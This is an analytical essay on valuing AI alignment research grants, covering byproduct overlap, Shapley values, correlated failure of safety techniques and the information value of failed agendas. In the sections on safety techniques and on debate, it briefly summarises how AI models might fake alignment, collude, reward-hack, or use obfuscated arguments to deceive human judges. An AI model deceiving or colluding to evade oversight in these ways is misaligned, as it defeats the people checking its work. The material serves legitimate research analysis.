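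| Which byproducts could remove this part | Size | Times counted when she adds the separate values |
|---|---|---|
| Only the tool | 0.5 bp | 1 |
| Only the concept | 0.5 bp | 1 |
| Only the researchers | 0.5 bp | 1 |
| Either the tool or the researchers | 1 bp | 2 |
| Any of the three | 0.5 bp | 3 |
| Total | 3 bp | 5 bp in all |

For example, the tool's separate value of 2 bp consists of 0.5 bp that only it could remove, 1 bp it shares with the researchers, and 0.5 bp it shares with both other benefits. Most of the double counting occurs because the tool and the researchers would often catch the same problems.

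She could also undercount the value. Suppose she asks how much higher the risk would be if the programme produced everything except the tool. The answer is 0.5 bp, because the other two byproducts would still remove 2.5 bp. The answer is the same for the concept and for the researchers. Each answer is correct, but they add up to only 1.5 bp, half the value of the set, because each leaves out any risk reduction that another byproduct could have provided instead.

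Adding the byproducts one at a time always gives 3 bp, but the credit for each depends on the order:

| Order | Tool | Concept | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool, concept, researchers | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tool, researchers, concept | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Concept, tool, researchers | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Concept, researchers, tool | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Researchers, tool, concept | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Researchers, concept, tool | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
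| Average | 1.17 | 0.67 | 1.17 |

An applicant who wants to promote the tool can list it first and claim 2 bp, while a critic who lists it last will allow only 0.5 bp. If they agree on the facts, they will get the same total but can still disagree about how much of it to credit to the tool.

### Sharing out the credit

The averages in the bottom row are Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced to divide the gains from cooperation. In this example, the method splits each part of the risk equally among the byproducts that could remove it. The tool gets all of the 0.5 bp that only it could remove, half of the 1 bp that either it or the researchers could remove, and a third of the 0.5 bp that any of the three could remove, for a total of 1.17 bp.

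Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, recommends using the Shapley value to divide credit among donors and charities. The shares always add up to the total, interchangeable contributors get equal shares, and nobody gains by arriving first or last. For example, Newton and Leibniz invented calculus at about the same time. Each would have invented it without the other, so the usual test of asking what would have happened without him gives both men zero credit, while the Shapley value gives each half.

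The shares also depend on how the analyst groups the contributors. If she treats the tool and the concept as one item, the researchers' share rises from 1.17 to 1.25 bp, although their work hasn't changed. The effect can be much larger, as in Sempere's example of an Indian state that vaccinates 30% of its 10 million people and a charity that raises this to 35% by sending reminders at a cost of $100,000. If the government counts as one contributor, the charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations, at $0.40 each. If the government counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity gets credit for about 45,000, at $2.20 each.

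Shapley values are also a poor guide to what to fund next. In another of Sempere's examples, an organisation has a job worth 100 units of good, and three qualified people who are otherwise idle could fill it. The organisation gets 75 units of credit and each candidate gets 8.33. If the invented agenda trained a fourth candidate for the same job, each of the four would get 5 units, even though the fourth would make no difference. A funder deciding whether to pay for that training should consider what it would change, not the fourth candidate's Shapley value.

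For the ladder, the analyst needs only the joint value of 3 bp, so she can skip the split. The split is useful if she wants to publish a separate figure for each byproduct and have the figures add up correctly.

### When separate values add up to too little

The byproducts discussed so far are substitutes, so having one makes the others less useful. Other byproducts are complements, which are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* (Côté and Steuwer, 2022) describes two farmers who need to move a lump of hardened magma that neither can lift alone. The first farmer to arrive achieves nothing, and the second seems to produce the entire result. A landowner who concluded from the first worker's failure that labour was useless would never hire anyone.

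A research tool can be like this if only the people who built it know how to run it. Suppose such a tool is worth nothing by itself, its trained users are worth 1 bp without it, and together they are worth 3 bp. Adding the separate values gives 1 bp, which is too little. Asking what the world would lose without each one gives 2 bp for the tool and 3 bp for the users, or 5 bp in total, which is too much. These errors are the reverse of those in the main example:

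| | Joint value | Sum of values alone | Sum of losses if each were missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool, concept and researchers (substitutes) | 3 bp | 5 bp | 1.5 bp |
| Tool that only trained users can run (complements) | 3 bp | 1 bp | 5 bp |

Complements can mislead funders as well as analysts. Sempere considers two donors with $1,000 each. They could jointly fund project P, which needs the full $2,000 and produces 15 units of good, or each could fund a separate $1,000 project worth 10 units. If both fund P, each can truthfully say that 15 units depended on their money. That looks better than 10, but the separate projects would have produced 20 units in total. If the donors use Shapley values instead, each counts only 7.5 units for P and chooses the separate project.

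The advice changes if Bob has already paid for P and cannot get his money back. Alice can now produce 15 units by joining him or 10 by going elsewhere, so she should join him, even though her Shapley share of P is still 7.5. A funder deciding whether to complete someone else's half-finished tool is in Alice's position, and its estimate of what would happen without the grant should include the money others have irrevocably spent.

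Two byproducts can be substitutes in one use and complements in another. The trained researchers might make the tool far more effective but also find some of the flaws the tool would have found without them. A joint value close to the sum of the separate values is therefore only weak evidence of no overlap, because the two effects may have cancelled out.

### Other places to look for overlap

The same benefit can appear twice elsewhere in an estimate, sometimes under headings that look unrelated.

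The ladder already removes the smallest overlap in the invented agenda, which is between the byproducts and full success. Adding the 3 bp to the success row would inflate the estimate by only 2% of 3 bp, or 0.06 bp. Making the same mistake in the row for the restricted version would add another 0.24 bp. For an agenda with a 50% chance of success and byproducts worth 20 bp, the error in the success row alone would be 10 bp.

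A larger overlap can arise when part of the researchers' value is the chance that they will finish the same agenda later. Suppose they have a 0.2% chance of doing so after the programme fails. That chance is worth

0.2% × 500 bp = 1 bp

or half of the 2 bp that the analyst gave them. It belongs in their value if her 2% chance of success covers only the period of the grant. If the 2% means that the team succeeds eventually, she has already counted it. Even in the first case, she needs to check who will pay for the later work. If finishing the proof takes another $20 million, a second funder may count the same 1 bp when deciding whether to provide it. The two grants would then be complements, like Alice's and Bob's donations, and the funders should judge the whole plan against its full cost.

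The value of extra researchers also overlaps with the value of the papers they will write. Callen explains that statisticians can calculate GDP either from what people buy or from what they earn, and that in theory the two totals are the same. Adding the baker's wages to the price of the bread would count the same value twice. Suppose the agenda's 200 extra researcher-years are worth 2 bp and will produce 400 papers. If the analyst also values the papers at 0.005 bp each, she adds another 2 bp for the same work. Quality-adjusted research years already count the research people will do, so an estimate that uses them needs no separate line for papers. Costs can overlap too, which is why Florio and colleagues subtracted CERN's payments to the collider's experiments from the experiments' own spending.

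The overlap between a concept and a tool depends on how people use them. In the worked example, 0.5 bp of the concept's value comes from work that neither the tool nor the researchers could replace. For instance, a company might use the concept to redesign its safety tests without ever running the software. The other 0.5 bp overlaps with both other byproducts. If the concept turned out to have no use beyond the tool, the analyst should drop the concept's line.

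An estimate may also count the same byproduct under two agendas in one portfolio. Suppose a funder supports a second agenda much like the invented one, and each has a 40% chance of leaving only byproducts, worth 3 bp. Valued separately, these outcomes contribute 1.2 bp per agenda, or 2.4 bp in total. But if both agendas would produce the same tool and ideas, and train people for the same few jobs, a second set of byproducts adds nothing. If the agendas' outcomes are independent, the chance of getting at least one set is 64%, so the byproducts are worth 1.92 bp in total. If the two agendas always end the same way, the total is only 1.2 bp.

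The problem is harder to notice when several organisations were all necessary for one result. Sempere imagines four organisations that each spend $5,000 and together save one life. Each can truthfully report that its $5,000 saved a life, but saving another life in the same way would cost $20,000. Alignment programmes can also count one person several times. If a researcher took an introductory course, then won a fellowship and then joined the invented agenda, all three programmes may list her as their own success.

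Estimates for a portfolio can leave out harms in a similar way. Sempere supposes that ten people each release a copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and that the first release causes all the damage. Each can say that the other nine would have caused the damage anyway. A funder whose grantees would each publish the same dangerous finding should count the harm once for the whole portfolio instead of setting it to zero for each grant.

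### Limits when nobody can measure the overlap

All of this depends on values for combinations that nobody has observed. Côté and Steuwer raise this objection to Shapley values, which require estimating what every possible group of contributors would achieve. Three byproducts have seven possible combinations, and ten have 1,023.

Côté and Steuwer mainly discuss charities that try to end harmful customs. Footbinding in China lasted a thousand years and then ended within a generation, once a large enough minority had stopped. Before that point, persuading one more family did little visible good, and nobody could have known how many families it would take. Past cases may not help much, because people can disagree about which ones are similar enough. Côté and Steuwer conclude that charity evaluators should admit that their methods distinguish between charities less well than they would like.

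The analyst can't measure the overlap between her three byproducts either, but she can put limits on it. If no byproduct does harm, the set must be worth at least as much as its most valuable member. If the byproducts are substitutes, the set cannot be worth more than the separate values added together. So

largest separate value ≤ joint value ≤ sum of separate values

which here means between 2 and 5 bp. The row for tools, concepts and people has a probability of 40%, so it contributes between 0.8 and 2 bp to the ladder:

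| Joint value of the byproducts | Ladder total | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bp (complete overlap) | 12.1 bp | $1.65 million |
| 3 bp (her estimate) | 12.5 bp | $1.60 million |
| 5 bp (no overlap) | 13.3 bp | $1.504 million |

The funder's limit is $1.5 million per basis point, so the programme narrowly fails even with no overlap. If the other figures are right, studying the overlap further cannot change the decision. With a limit of $1.6 million, the programme would pass only if the byproducts were worth at least 3 bp together, so more work on the overlap might be worthwhile.

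Estimates for pairs can narrow the range. If the best pair, the tool and the concept, is worth 2.5 bp, all three byproducts must be worth at least that much. The researchers add only 0.5 bp to the tool alone. If each byproduct adds less as the set grows, the researchers can add at most 0.5 bp to the tool and the concept together, so the set is worth at most 3 bp. The analyst's estimate of 3 bp is therefore at the top of the range her pair values allow, and she might reasonably choose a lower one.

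The upper limit does not apply to complements. The tool that only trained users can run belongs to a set worth 3 bp, three times the sum of the separate values. Côté and Steuwer's objection is much harder to answer in such cases, because the missing estimate is the value of the whole set, and the separate values are a poor guide to it. The analyst has to value the complete system directly, as in the example of the verifier that depends on other groups' work.

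### A procedure for grantmakers

A grantmaker can check for most of these problems in an afternoon:

1. List the byproducts, and write down who would use each one and how that use would lower the risk. If an item matters only through another item on the list, keep it as a note but give it no value of its own.
2. Decide whether the main goal's chance of success covers only the grant period or also later work. If it covers later work, remove the chance of finishing the agenda from the researchers' value.
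3. Value each remaining byproduct alone, compared with a world without the grant.
4. For each pair, ask whether having one would make the other more or less useful. Treat strong complements as a single item and value them together.
5. Estimate the joint value of the whole set. If the remaining items are substitutes, check that the estimate lies between the largest separate value and the sum.
6. Enter the joint value in the ladder's row for outcomes that leave only byproducts. Do not add it to the rows for full success or a restricted version.
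7. Look for the same tools, people and harms in the funder's other grants, and count any that appear twice only once for the portfolio.
8. Recalculate the total with the lowest and highest plausible joint values. If the decision is the same, stop there. If it changes, estimate the pairs that matter most.
9. If the write-up needs a separate figure for each byproduct, divide the joint value by the Shapley method and state how the items were grouped.

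## Whether byproducts keep their value when the agenda fails

The analyst values the tool, the concept and the trained researchers at 3 bp in total, after allowing for overlap. She estimated this by imagining a world much like today's, in which several other groups work on alignment and have time to use the byproducts. But the 3 bp applies to a row of the ladder in which the programme has missed its main goal, and the reason it missed may also make the byproducts less useful. For example, if no method can align powerful AI, a good tool for testing alignment methods will prevent few disasters.

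### Why the average misleads

The row's contribution depends on whether the programme leaves only byproducts (B) and on how much risk those byproducts would remove in the world that results (U). The average of a product is

average of (B × U) = average of B × average of U + covariance of B and U

The covariance between the byproducts' usefulness and the programme's failure to produce anything better is negative if the byproducts tend to be less useful than average when the programme fails in this way. It is zero if the two are unrelated.

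Let B be 1 if the programme ends in this row and 0 otherwise, so that its average is 40%. If the byproducts' usefulness averages 3 bp and has no covariance with B, the row contributes 1.2 bp, as on the ladder. But if the byproducts would remove 1.8 bp in the worlds where the programme ends in this row and 3.8 bp in the other 60%, their usefulness still averages 3 bp, but its covariance with B is −0.48 bp, so the row contributes 0.72 bp.

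To estimate the covariance, the analyst needs to consider why the programme might fail.

### Four reasons for failure

Suppose she divides the endings in this row by what stopped the programme:

| Cause of failure | Share of these endings | Byproducts worth | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is hard for every method | 40% | 1 bp | 0.4 bp |
| AI arrived too soon | 20% | 0.5 bp | 0.1 bp |
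| A simpler method sufficed | 20% | 0.5 bp | 0.1 bp |
| An obstacle peculiar to this agenda | 20% | 6 bp | 1.2 bp |
| Average | | | 1.8 bp |

If alignment is hard for everyone, the tool may catch some crude failures, but the people who adopt it will probably fail too. If catastrophe is nearly certain, even a real advance reduces the risk by only a few basis points, as the log odds showed. If AI arrives too soon, other groups have little time to adopt anything. If a simpler method was enough, little risk is left to remove. The remaining case is the only one in which other groups still have a problem, a reasonable chance of solving it, and time to use the byproducts.

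The byproducts are now worth 1.8 bp instead of 3. The ladder's total falls from 12.5 bp to about 12.0, and the cost rises from $1.6 million to about $1.66 million per basis point. Two thirds of the remaining 1.8 bp comes from the one ending in five with a peculiar cause. If that share is w and the other three causes keep their proportions, the byproducts are worth

0.75 + 5.25w bp

so w would have to be about 43% to justify the original 3 bp.

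The shares describe only the endings that leave useful byproducts, which may differ from failures in general. If powerful AI arrives halfway through the programme, the team may have neither a finished tool nor fully trained people, and that ending belongs in the "nothing usable" row. An analyst who copies her shares from a forecast about all failures will probably give early AI too much weight.

The main goal needs the same scrutiny, because the programme is more likely to succeed if alignment is fairly easy, and in that case another team may succeed as well. Suppose the analyst has overlooked this, and other methods would have been enough in a fifth of the worlds where the programme succeeds. The average success is then worth 400 bp instead of 500, which lowers the total by 2 bp, about four times as much as the correction to the byproducts. If she corrected only the byproducts, she would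 understate their share of the agenda's value.

### When failure makes byproducts more useful

The covariance can also be positive. Suppose many groups had been counting on the agenda's proof, and the proof fails at a mathematical step that none of them needs for anything else. They would have had little use for the tool if the proof had succeeded, but now they need a substitute, and the tool may be the best one available. If this cause accounted for half of the endings, general difficulty for 20%, and the other two causes for 15% each, the byproducts would be worth 3.35 bp, more than the analyst's original figure.

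Christiano's case for ARC relies on having an alternative ready if existing methods break down. Suppose there is a 25% chance of that, and a byproduct would then reduce risk by 8 basis points (bp) but would otherwise be useless. The byproduct is worth 2 bp on average, but only 0.5 bp if whatever breaks the existing methods would also disable it three times out of four. Its value as a backup therefore depends on whether different alignment methods fail for the same reasons.

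### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Many AI developers now plan to combine several imperfect safety techniques, so *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines whether such techniques would fail together. Suppose ten techniques each have a 10% chance of failing, and a catastrophe happens only if all ten fail. The chance of catastrophe is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one in ten if the techniques always fail together. *What are the odds?* (2025) makes a similar point about models of AI risk that assume four layers of protection. If some layers exist only when others do, there may really be only two.

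Dung and Mai compared these techniques:

- **Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)** trains a model on people's ratings of its outputs.
- **Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF)** uses another AI's ratings, guided by written rules.
- **Weak-to-strong generalization** trains a capable model under a less capable supervisor.
- **Debate** has two AI systems argue in front of a human judge.
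- **Iterated amplification** has a person split hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs, then trains stronger AIs on the combined results.
- **Representation engineering** finds and changes the internal activity that goes with traits such as honesty.
- **Scientist AI** is the predictor without goals that LawZero is building.

For each technique, they asked whether any of seven conditions would give it a non-negligible chance of failing. They argued from published research and ran no experiments of their own.

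| Condition | Techniques it threatens | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost or lost performance | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
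| AI systems collude | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes broad misbehaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Models carry alignment training over to new situations in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization share almost all their weaknesses. The main exception is collusion between AIs, which does not threaten RLHF because RLHF does not depend on AI feedback. Debate and representation engineering complement each other well, since dangerous generalization is the only condition in the table that threatens both.

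Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and some of their entries are debatable. For example, their table lists iterated amplification as resistant to deception and collusion, but they say in their discussion that it may be prone to both. The table also doesn't give the probability of each failure condition. Two techniques with the same weaknesses might seldom fail together if the conditions that defeat them are rare, while a single very likely condition could defeat most techniques at once.

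### What a borrowed tool brings with it

The comparison covers whole techniques, but similar reasoning applies to tools that pass from one agenda to another. High adoption is a poor sign that a tool will keep its value, because the groups most likely to adopt it use methods like those it was made for and are likely to share the original agenda's weaknesses. For example, a weak-to-strong project could easily reuse an RLHF project's software for collecting human ratings. If the RLHF project failed because people could no longer judge the model's work, the weak-to-strong project will probably have the same trouble.

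Representation engineering is an exception. Dung and Mai think developers could combine it fairly easily with today's usual training methods, yet it avoids four of the six weaknesses of weak-to-strong generalization. By this reasoning, a failed interpretability agenda could leave more that feedback-based projects can use than a failed feedback-based agenda would.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate for a safety test. Suppose a company's existing test misses 10% of dangerous models, and a tool from the failed agenda also misses 10%. If the correlation between their misses is ρ, the chance that both miss the same model is

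0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9

| Correlation (ρ) | Both tests miss | Reduction due to the new tool |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9 points |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 4.5 points |
| 1 | 10% | 0 points |

The tool is equally accurate in all three cases, so an analyst who knew only its error rate could not tell whether it had any value to this company.

Researchers have measured shared errors in one sort of tool, language models that judge the outputs of other models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the errors of judges from different companies are about as correlated as those of judges from the same company. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites an earlier study of more than 350 language models whose errors also depended substantially on one another. A funder therefore cannot assume that a tool makes different errors because a different organisation made it. Comparing the judges'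 verdicts will not expose an error they all make, because it causes no disagreement.

Shared errors can affect research findings too. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that researchers can't directly measure whether a very advanced AI is aligned, so they rely on substitutes such as honesty tests, and their uncertainties about separate results will be correlated. If the invented agenda's concept and tool rely on the same honesty test, a flaw in that test could ruin both.

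### Early AI and late AI

If AI arrives too soon, trained people may lose more of their value than a finished tool. Toby Ord argued in a 2014 article for the Global Priorities Project that people should do training and recruitment early, because the benefits last for years, and leave much of the research on specific risks until they can see the problem more clearly. He found it plausible that specific research done too early would be worth less than a tenth of the same work done later. Trained people can move to another problem if the first guess was wrong, but a specialised tool often can't be used for anything else. The invented agenda's researchers should therefore keep their value fairly well if the agenda fails because of an obstacle specific to it, but poorly if it fails because AI arrives too soon.

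Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared work for early AI, within 20 years, with work for late AI, 20 to 70 years away. His first model covers the direct value of research. On his logarithmic curve, an extra year of work helps less when more people will eventually work on the problem. The value of work for early AI relative to work for late AI is

odds of early AI × relative usefulness of today's work × (total work on late AI / total work on early AI)

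The median guesses of his colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, whose product is 3.3. By these guesses, direct work was about three times as valuable for early AI, even though his colleagues thought early AI was much less likely.

His second model covers growth. It assumes that work attracts more work, so that a field that is 1% larger today will stay 1% larger. The benefit then no longer depends on when AI arrives, and the ratio becomes

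odds of early AI × (past work on late AI / past work on early AI)

With a median of 3 for the last term, this is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so growth work was about one and a half times as valuable for late AI.

Cotton-Barratt designed the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. Each median came from only five to eight guesses, which varied widely. The first model gives a ratio of 0.12 with all the lowest guesses and 153 with all the highest.

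In the growth result, late AI comes out ahead only because his colleagues thought it more than four times as likely as early AI. If the two were equally likely and nothing else changed, growth work for early AI would be three times as valuable as growth work for late AI. The model also leaves out the delay between training someone and getting useful research from her, which is the main reason to expect less from trainees when time is short.

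The value of the invented agenda's 20 trainees depends on when powerful AI arrives. The analyst's estimate of 2 bp assumed that each would do ten extra years of research. If powerful AI arrives two years after the programme ends, they will have done 40 extra years in total instead of 200, worth about 0.4 bp at the earlier rate of 0.01 bp per researcher-year. If it arrives after the field has done ten times as much research as it has so far, their 200 years are a much smaller share of the total and are worth only about 0.2 bp. But if they also teach others and keep the whole field 1.3% larger, they are worth about 2 bp. Trained people are therefore worth least when AI arrives soon, provided that with more time they would have helped the field grow.

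Direct work can also create some of this capacity. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?* notes that research aimed at early AI builds a community that can move to other problems if AI comes late. It still advises funders to concentrate on AI arriving around 2035, partly because large sums are hard to spend well without time to train people.

### Independent inputs in simulations

Correlation between a model's inputs affects the average result when the model multiplies them, as most estimates of catastrophe risk do, but not when it only adds them, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model draws every input independently, and Rethink Priorities warned that correlations it had left out could reverse the model's results. For example, projects to reduce existential risk might be more likely to backfire in worlds where humanity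 would have spread quickly through space. Their expected value might then be massively negative, because the harm would fall on the largest possible futures. Rethink Priorities had no particular evidence for this correlation, and thought independence might be the best assumption until someone proposed a specific alternative.

Correlation between steps can change an estimate a lot, even in a short calculation. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%. He multiplied probabilities for the successive steps of an argument, mixing survey answers from different people. The 1.6% is a geometric mean, but an expected-value calculation needs the ordinary average, which is about 9.6%. Keeping each person's answers together raises that average to about 17.3%, presumably because people who think one step is likely tend to think the others are too.

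An analyst who doesn't know the correlations can try several. *Investigating Input Correlation in Probabilistic Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) describes a model of a hypothetical medical treatment that users can run with no correlation, with correlation only among similar inputs, or with correlation among all of them. A similar check on the ladder gives:

| Assumption about the byproducts | Worth | Ladder total | Cost per basis point |
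|---|---|---|---|
| Useless whenever the agenda fails | 0 bp | 11.3 bp | $1.77 million |
| The four causes in the first table | 1.8 bp | 12.0 bp | $1.66 million |
| No connection with failure | 3 bp | 12.5 bp | $1.60 million |
| A peculiar obstacle in half of the endings | 3.35 bp | 12.6 bp | $1.58 million |

None of these brings the programme under the funder's limit of $1.5 million. The correlation would matter much more for an agenda justified mainly by its byproducts.

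### Evidence for the weights

The 40% for general difficulty should depend on how well current methods work as models improve. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests treating persistent trouble with deception, jailbreaks and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how people score a model) as evidence that alignment is hard. Fixes that keep working on larger models would be evidence that it is easier. A problem that recurs in models from several developers with different training methods is stronger evidence of difficulty than one that appears with only one method.

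Forecasts that bear on the 20% for early AI disagree sharply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance of artificial general intelligence before 2100 and, if it comes, a 25% chance that it comes by 2039, which implies about a 20% chance by 2039. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, and concludes that a project that needs five years to produce its benefits keeps about 80% of its expected value.

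The byproducts are worth 1.3 bp if the analyst raises the weight on early AI to 50% and shrinks the others in proportion, and 2.0 bp if she lowers it to 5%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that many preparations may not mature in time on the shortest credible timelines, so she should also ask how soon after the grant anyone could use each byproduct.

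The 20% weight on a simpler method may be too low. Christiano's guess about existing methods implies a 70–80% chance that they will keep working until AI is broadly superhuman. They might still fail later, so the weight should be lower than 70–80%, but a weight of 60% would reduce the byproducts' estimated value to about 1.15 bp.

The weight that matters most is the one for an obstacle peculiar to the agenda, and no general forecast can supply it. Before making the grant, the funder can ask the team to list the conditions under which its main idea would fail, then ask the likely users of each byproduct whether they would still want it under those conditions. If a group already uses an early version of the byproduct for a purpose unrelated to the agenda's main idea, that is good evidence for a higher weight. If every likely user depends on the same unproved assumption as the agenda, the analyst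 should lower the weight.

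## What a failed agenda teaches

If a team has written down how its main idea could fail, the funder can later compare that list with what happened, and others may learn from the comparison. In her ladder, the analyst assigns a clear negative result a 15% chance and a value of 2 bp, but she has not yet explained where the 2 bp comes from.

### The value of changing a decision

Information value is the expected gain from the decisions that a finding changes. Analysts estimate it by comparing what people will choose once they know the finding with what they would have chosen otherwise. If the choices are the same, the finding has no information value, however interesting it is.

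Suppose funders plan to spend another $40 million on the agenda's approach. If they believe the negative result, they will move the money to other alignment research, which removes 1 bp more for every $10 million. The analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that they will act on it. The result is then worth

$40 million × (1 bp / $10 million) × 50% = 2 bp

and its 15% probability turns this into the 0.3 bp on the ladder.

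Each of these inputs is easy to overstate. If another team would have published the same finding a year later, and funders spend $10 million a year on the approach, the grant redirects only $10 million and the finding is worth 0.5 bp. If the funders had already lost interest, the finding is worth nothing. The gain per dollar also depends on where the money goes, because with logarithmic returns, extra money achieves little in a field that already has plenty.

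### How weak the evidence can be

The funders' response should depend on how much the failure proves. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance that an approach is feasible, and that a feasible approach would have had a 40% chance of succeeding by now. If it has not succeeded, Bayes' rule gives

(30% × 60%) / (30% × 60% + 70%) ≈ 20%

After one failure, the estimated chance that the approach is feasible is still more than half of what it was, because even a feasible approach would probably have failed by this point. A second failure of the same kind would lower the estimate to about 13%, and a third to about 8%.

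Researchers would learn even less if the invented agenda missed its main goal. Its 2% chance of success could be the product of a 30% chance that the approach is feasible and a 6.7% chance that the team finishes the work if it is. In that case, failure would lower the estimated chance that the approach is feasible from 30% to only 28.6%.

A proof of impossibility is much stronger evidence, but only where its assumptions hold. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, collects several such proofs. One shows that no procedure can always decide whether a sufficiently general program will have a given alignment property on every possible input. Großmann acknowledges that these are worst-case results and that it may still be possible to verify some restricted systems. If such a proof rules out half the ways the 30% approach might have worked, the estimate falls to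 15/85, or about 18%, hardly lower than after an ordinary failure.

Whether this changes a decision depends on what else the money could fund. Suppose $10 million spent on the approach reduces risk by 20 basis points if the approach is feasible and by nothing if it isn't, while $10 million spent elsewhere reduces risk by 5 basis points. Funders should then stop funding the approach once its chance of being feasible drops below 25%.

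| What funders learn | Chance that the approach is feasible | Expected value of $10 million spent on it | Value of the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% | 6 bp | |
| The invented agenda missed its main goal | 28.6% | 5.7 bp | 0 bp |
| An effort with a 40% chance, if feasible, failed | 20% | 4.1 bp | 1.8 bp |
| A proof rules out half of the ways it could work | 18% | 3.5 bp | 2.9 bp |
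| A proof rules out nine tenths of them | 4% | 0.8 bp | 8.4 bp |

The last column again assumes that $40 million is at stake and that funders have a 50% chance of acting. The analyst's 2 bp is about right for the third row. She should not apply it to the second row, where the funders have no reason to move the money. If they overreacted and moved it anyway, the failure would lead to a loss of almost 3 bp.

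The team can make failure more informative by naming an early test. If a feasible approach would pass the test nine times out of ten, and an infeasible one never would, failing it lowers the estimated chance that the approach is feasible from 30% to 4%. Failing the test is then as informative as the strongest proof in the table, and the test may cost far less than the full agenda. If the funder could pay for the test alone, what a failure would teach is a poor reason to fund the rest of the agenda.

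### When to return to an abandoned approach

So far the calculation has assumed that researchers either continue with an approach or leave it for good. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, shows why they may do better to return to an approach they left. In his model, one person looks for a breakthrough and can pay at any time to think up a new approach. Each approach is either flawed and never works, or valid and produces a breakthrough at a random time, sooner on average if the problem is easy.

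If the solver knows how hard the problem is, her best plan is to give each approach the same amount of effort, then drop it permanently. If she doesn't know, a failure could mean that the approach is flawed or that the problem is hard, and her best plan is to alternate between new approaches and old ones.

In one of Wu's numerical examples, each approach has a 75% chance of being valid, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. If a valid approach takes six months on average for an easy problem and a year for a hard one, the solver spends about 13 months on her first approach and the next 13 on a second. If neither has worked, she divides her time between the two for a month or two before she tries a third.

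By Wu's formulas, the chance that the first approach is valid falls from 75% to about 41% while she works on it, then rises to about 43% while she fails with the second. The second failure makes it more likely that the problem is hard, and on a hard problem even a valid approach would often have produced nothing in 13 months. But her chance of a quick breakthrough with the first approach keeps falling. She returns to it because a new approach would take effort to invent and now looks less promising too.

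Wu also finds that the solver should put more effort into her existing approaches each time before she looks for another. She never stops looking for new approaches if a hard problem is only slow to solve, but she should try only a limited number if it is impossible.

Alignment research differs from the model in several ways. Wu's main version treats the approaches as independently valid, but many alignment methods share weaknesses. His solver also has no fixed deadline. The model is still a reason to doubt that all $40 million will stay away from the old approach. If $10 million eventually returns, only $30 million has moved, and the result is worth 1.5 bp. The returning researchers will also need to know how far the first team got, which is one reason to pay for a careful record of a failure.

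### MIRI's private research

Open Philanthropy began funding MIRI in 2016 despite doubts about its research. In 2017, MIRI started looking for new foundations for AI that would be easier to align than systems built by today's usual training methods, and it kept most of this work private. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed". He could not tell whether the team had carried it out badly, the problem was too difficult, or the underlying theory was flawed.

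The failure changed decisions inside MIRI. Its research leaders shifted much of their attention to finding a more promising plan. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others began different experiments. Time pressure contributed, because Soares and Yudkowsky thought the work was too slow given how soon powerful AI might arrive. Researchers with no deadline could have drawn the same conclusions about the theory and continued the work.

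The rescue attempts fit Wu's argument that an unexplained failure may justify returning to an agenda. MIRI's leaders also remained pessimistic about most other alignment proposals and did not conclude that someone else's approach was better, so the expected gain from moving MIRI's money may have been small even by their own estimate.

Outsiders learned much less. They knew that two experienced researchers had lost hope, but because the research was private, they couldn't see which step had failed or check whether their own projects depended on it. The amount of money was also modest. MIRI spent a little over $7.4 million in 2020, so redirecting its whole budget would have taken more than five years to move the analyst's $40 million.

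### A flaw in AI debate

Debate between AI systems has a much better documented failure. Researchers hoped that the debaters could break a complicated claim into smaller ones until they reached one simple enough for a human judge to check. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe experiments in which people played the debaters and the judges. The researchers fixed several problems. For example, to stop debaters from exploiting ambiguous statements, they let an opponent question a saved copy of the debater who had made the statement.

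In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported a problem that they could not fix, which they called the obfuscated-arguments problem. A dishonest debater can build a long argument with a fatal error that nobody can find, even when both debaters know that the conclusion is false. They illustrated this with a huge number known to have prime factors that nobody has identified. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no factor below some value X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of the two claims must be wrong, but she would have to find a factor to say which.

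Other researchers had already warned that debaters might face problems too hard to compute. The new finding was that people could often create such problems in ordinary language, with arguments that looked much like honest ones. Barnes and Christiano turned to ways of trusting what a model has learned from data without checking each answer by debate. They thought they would learn more about this from machine learning experiments or theory than from more experiments with people.

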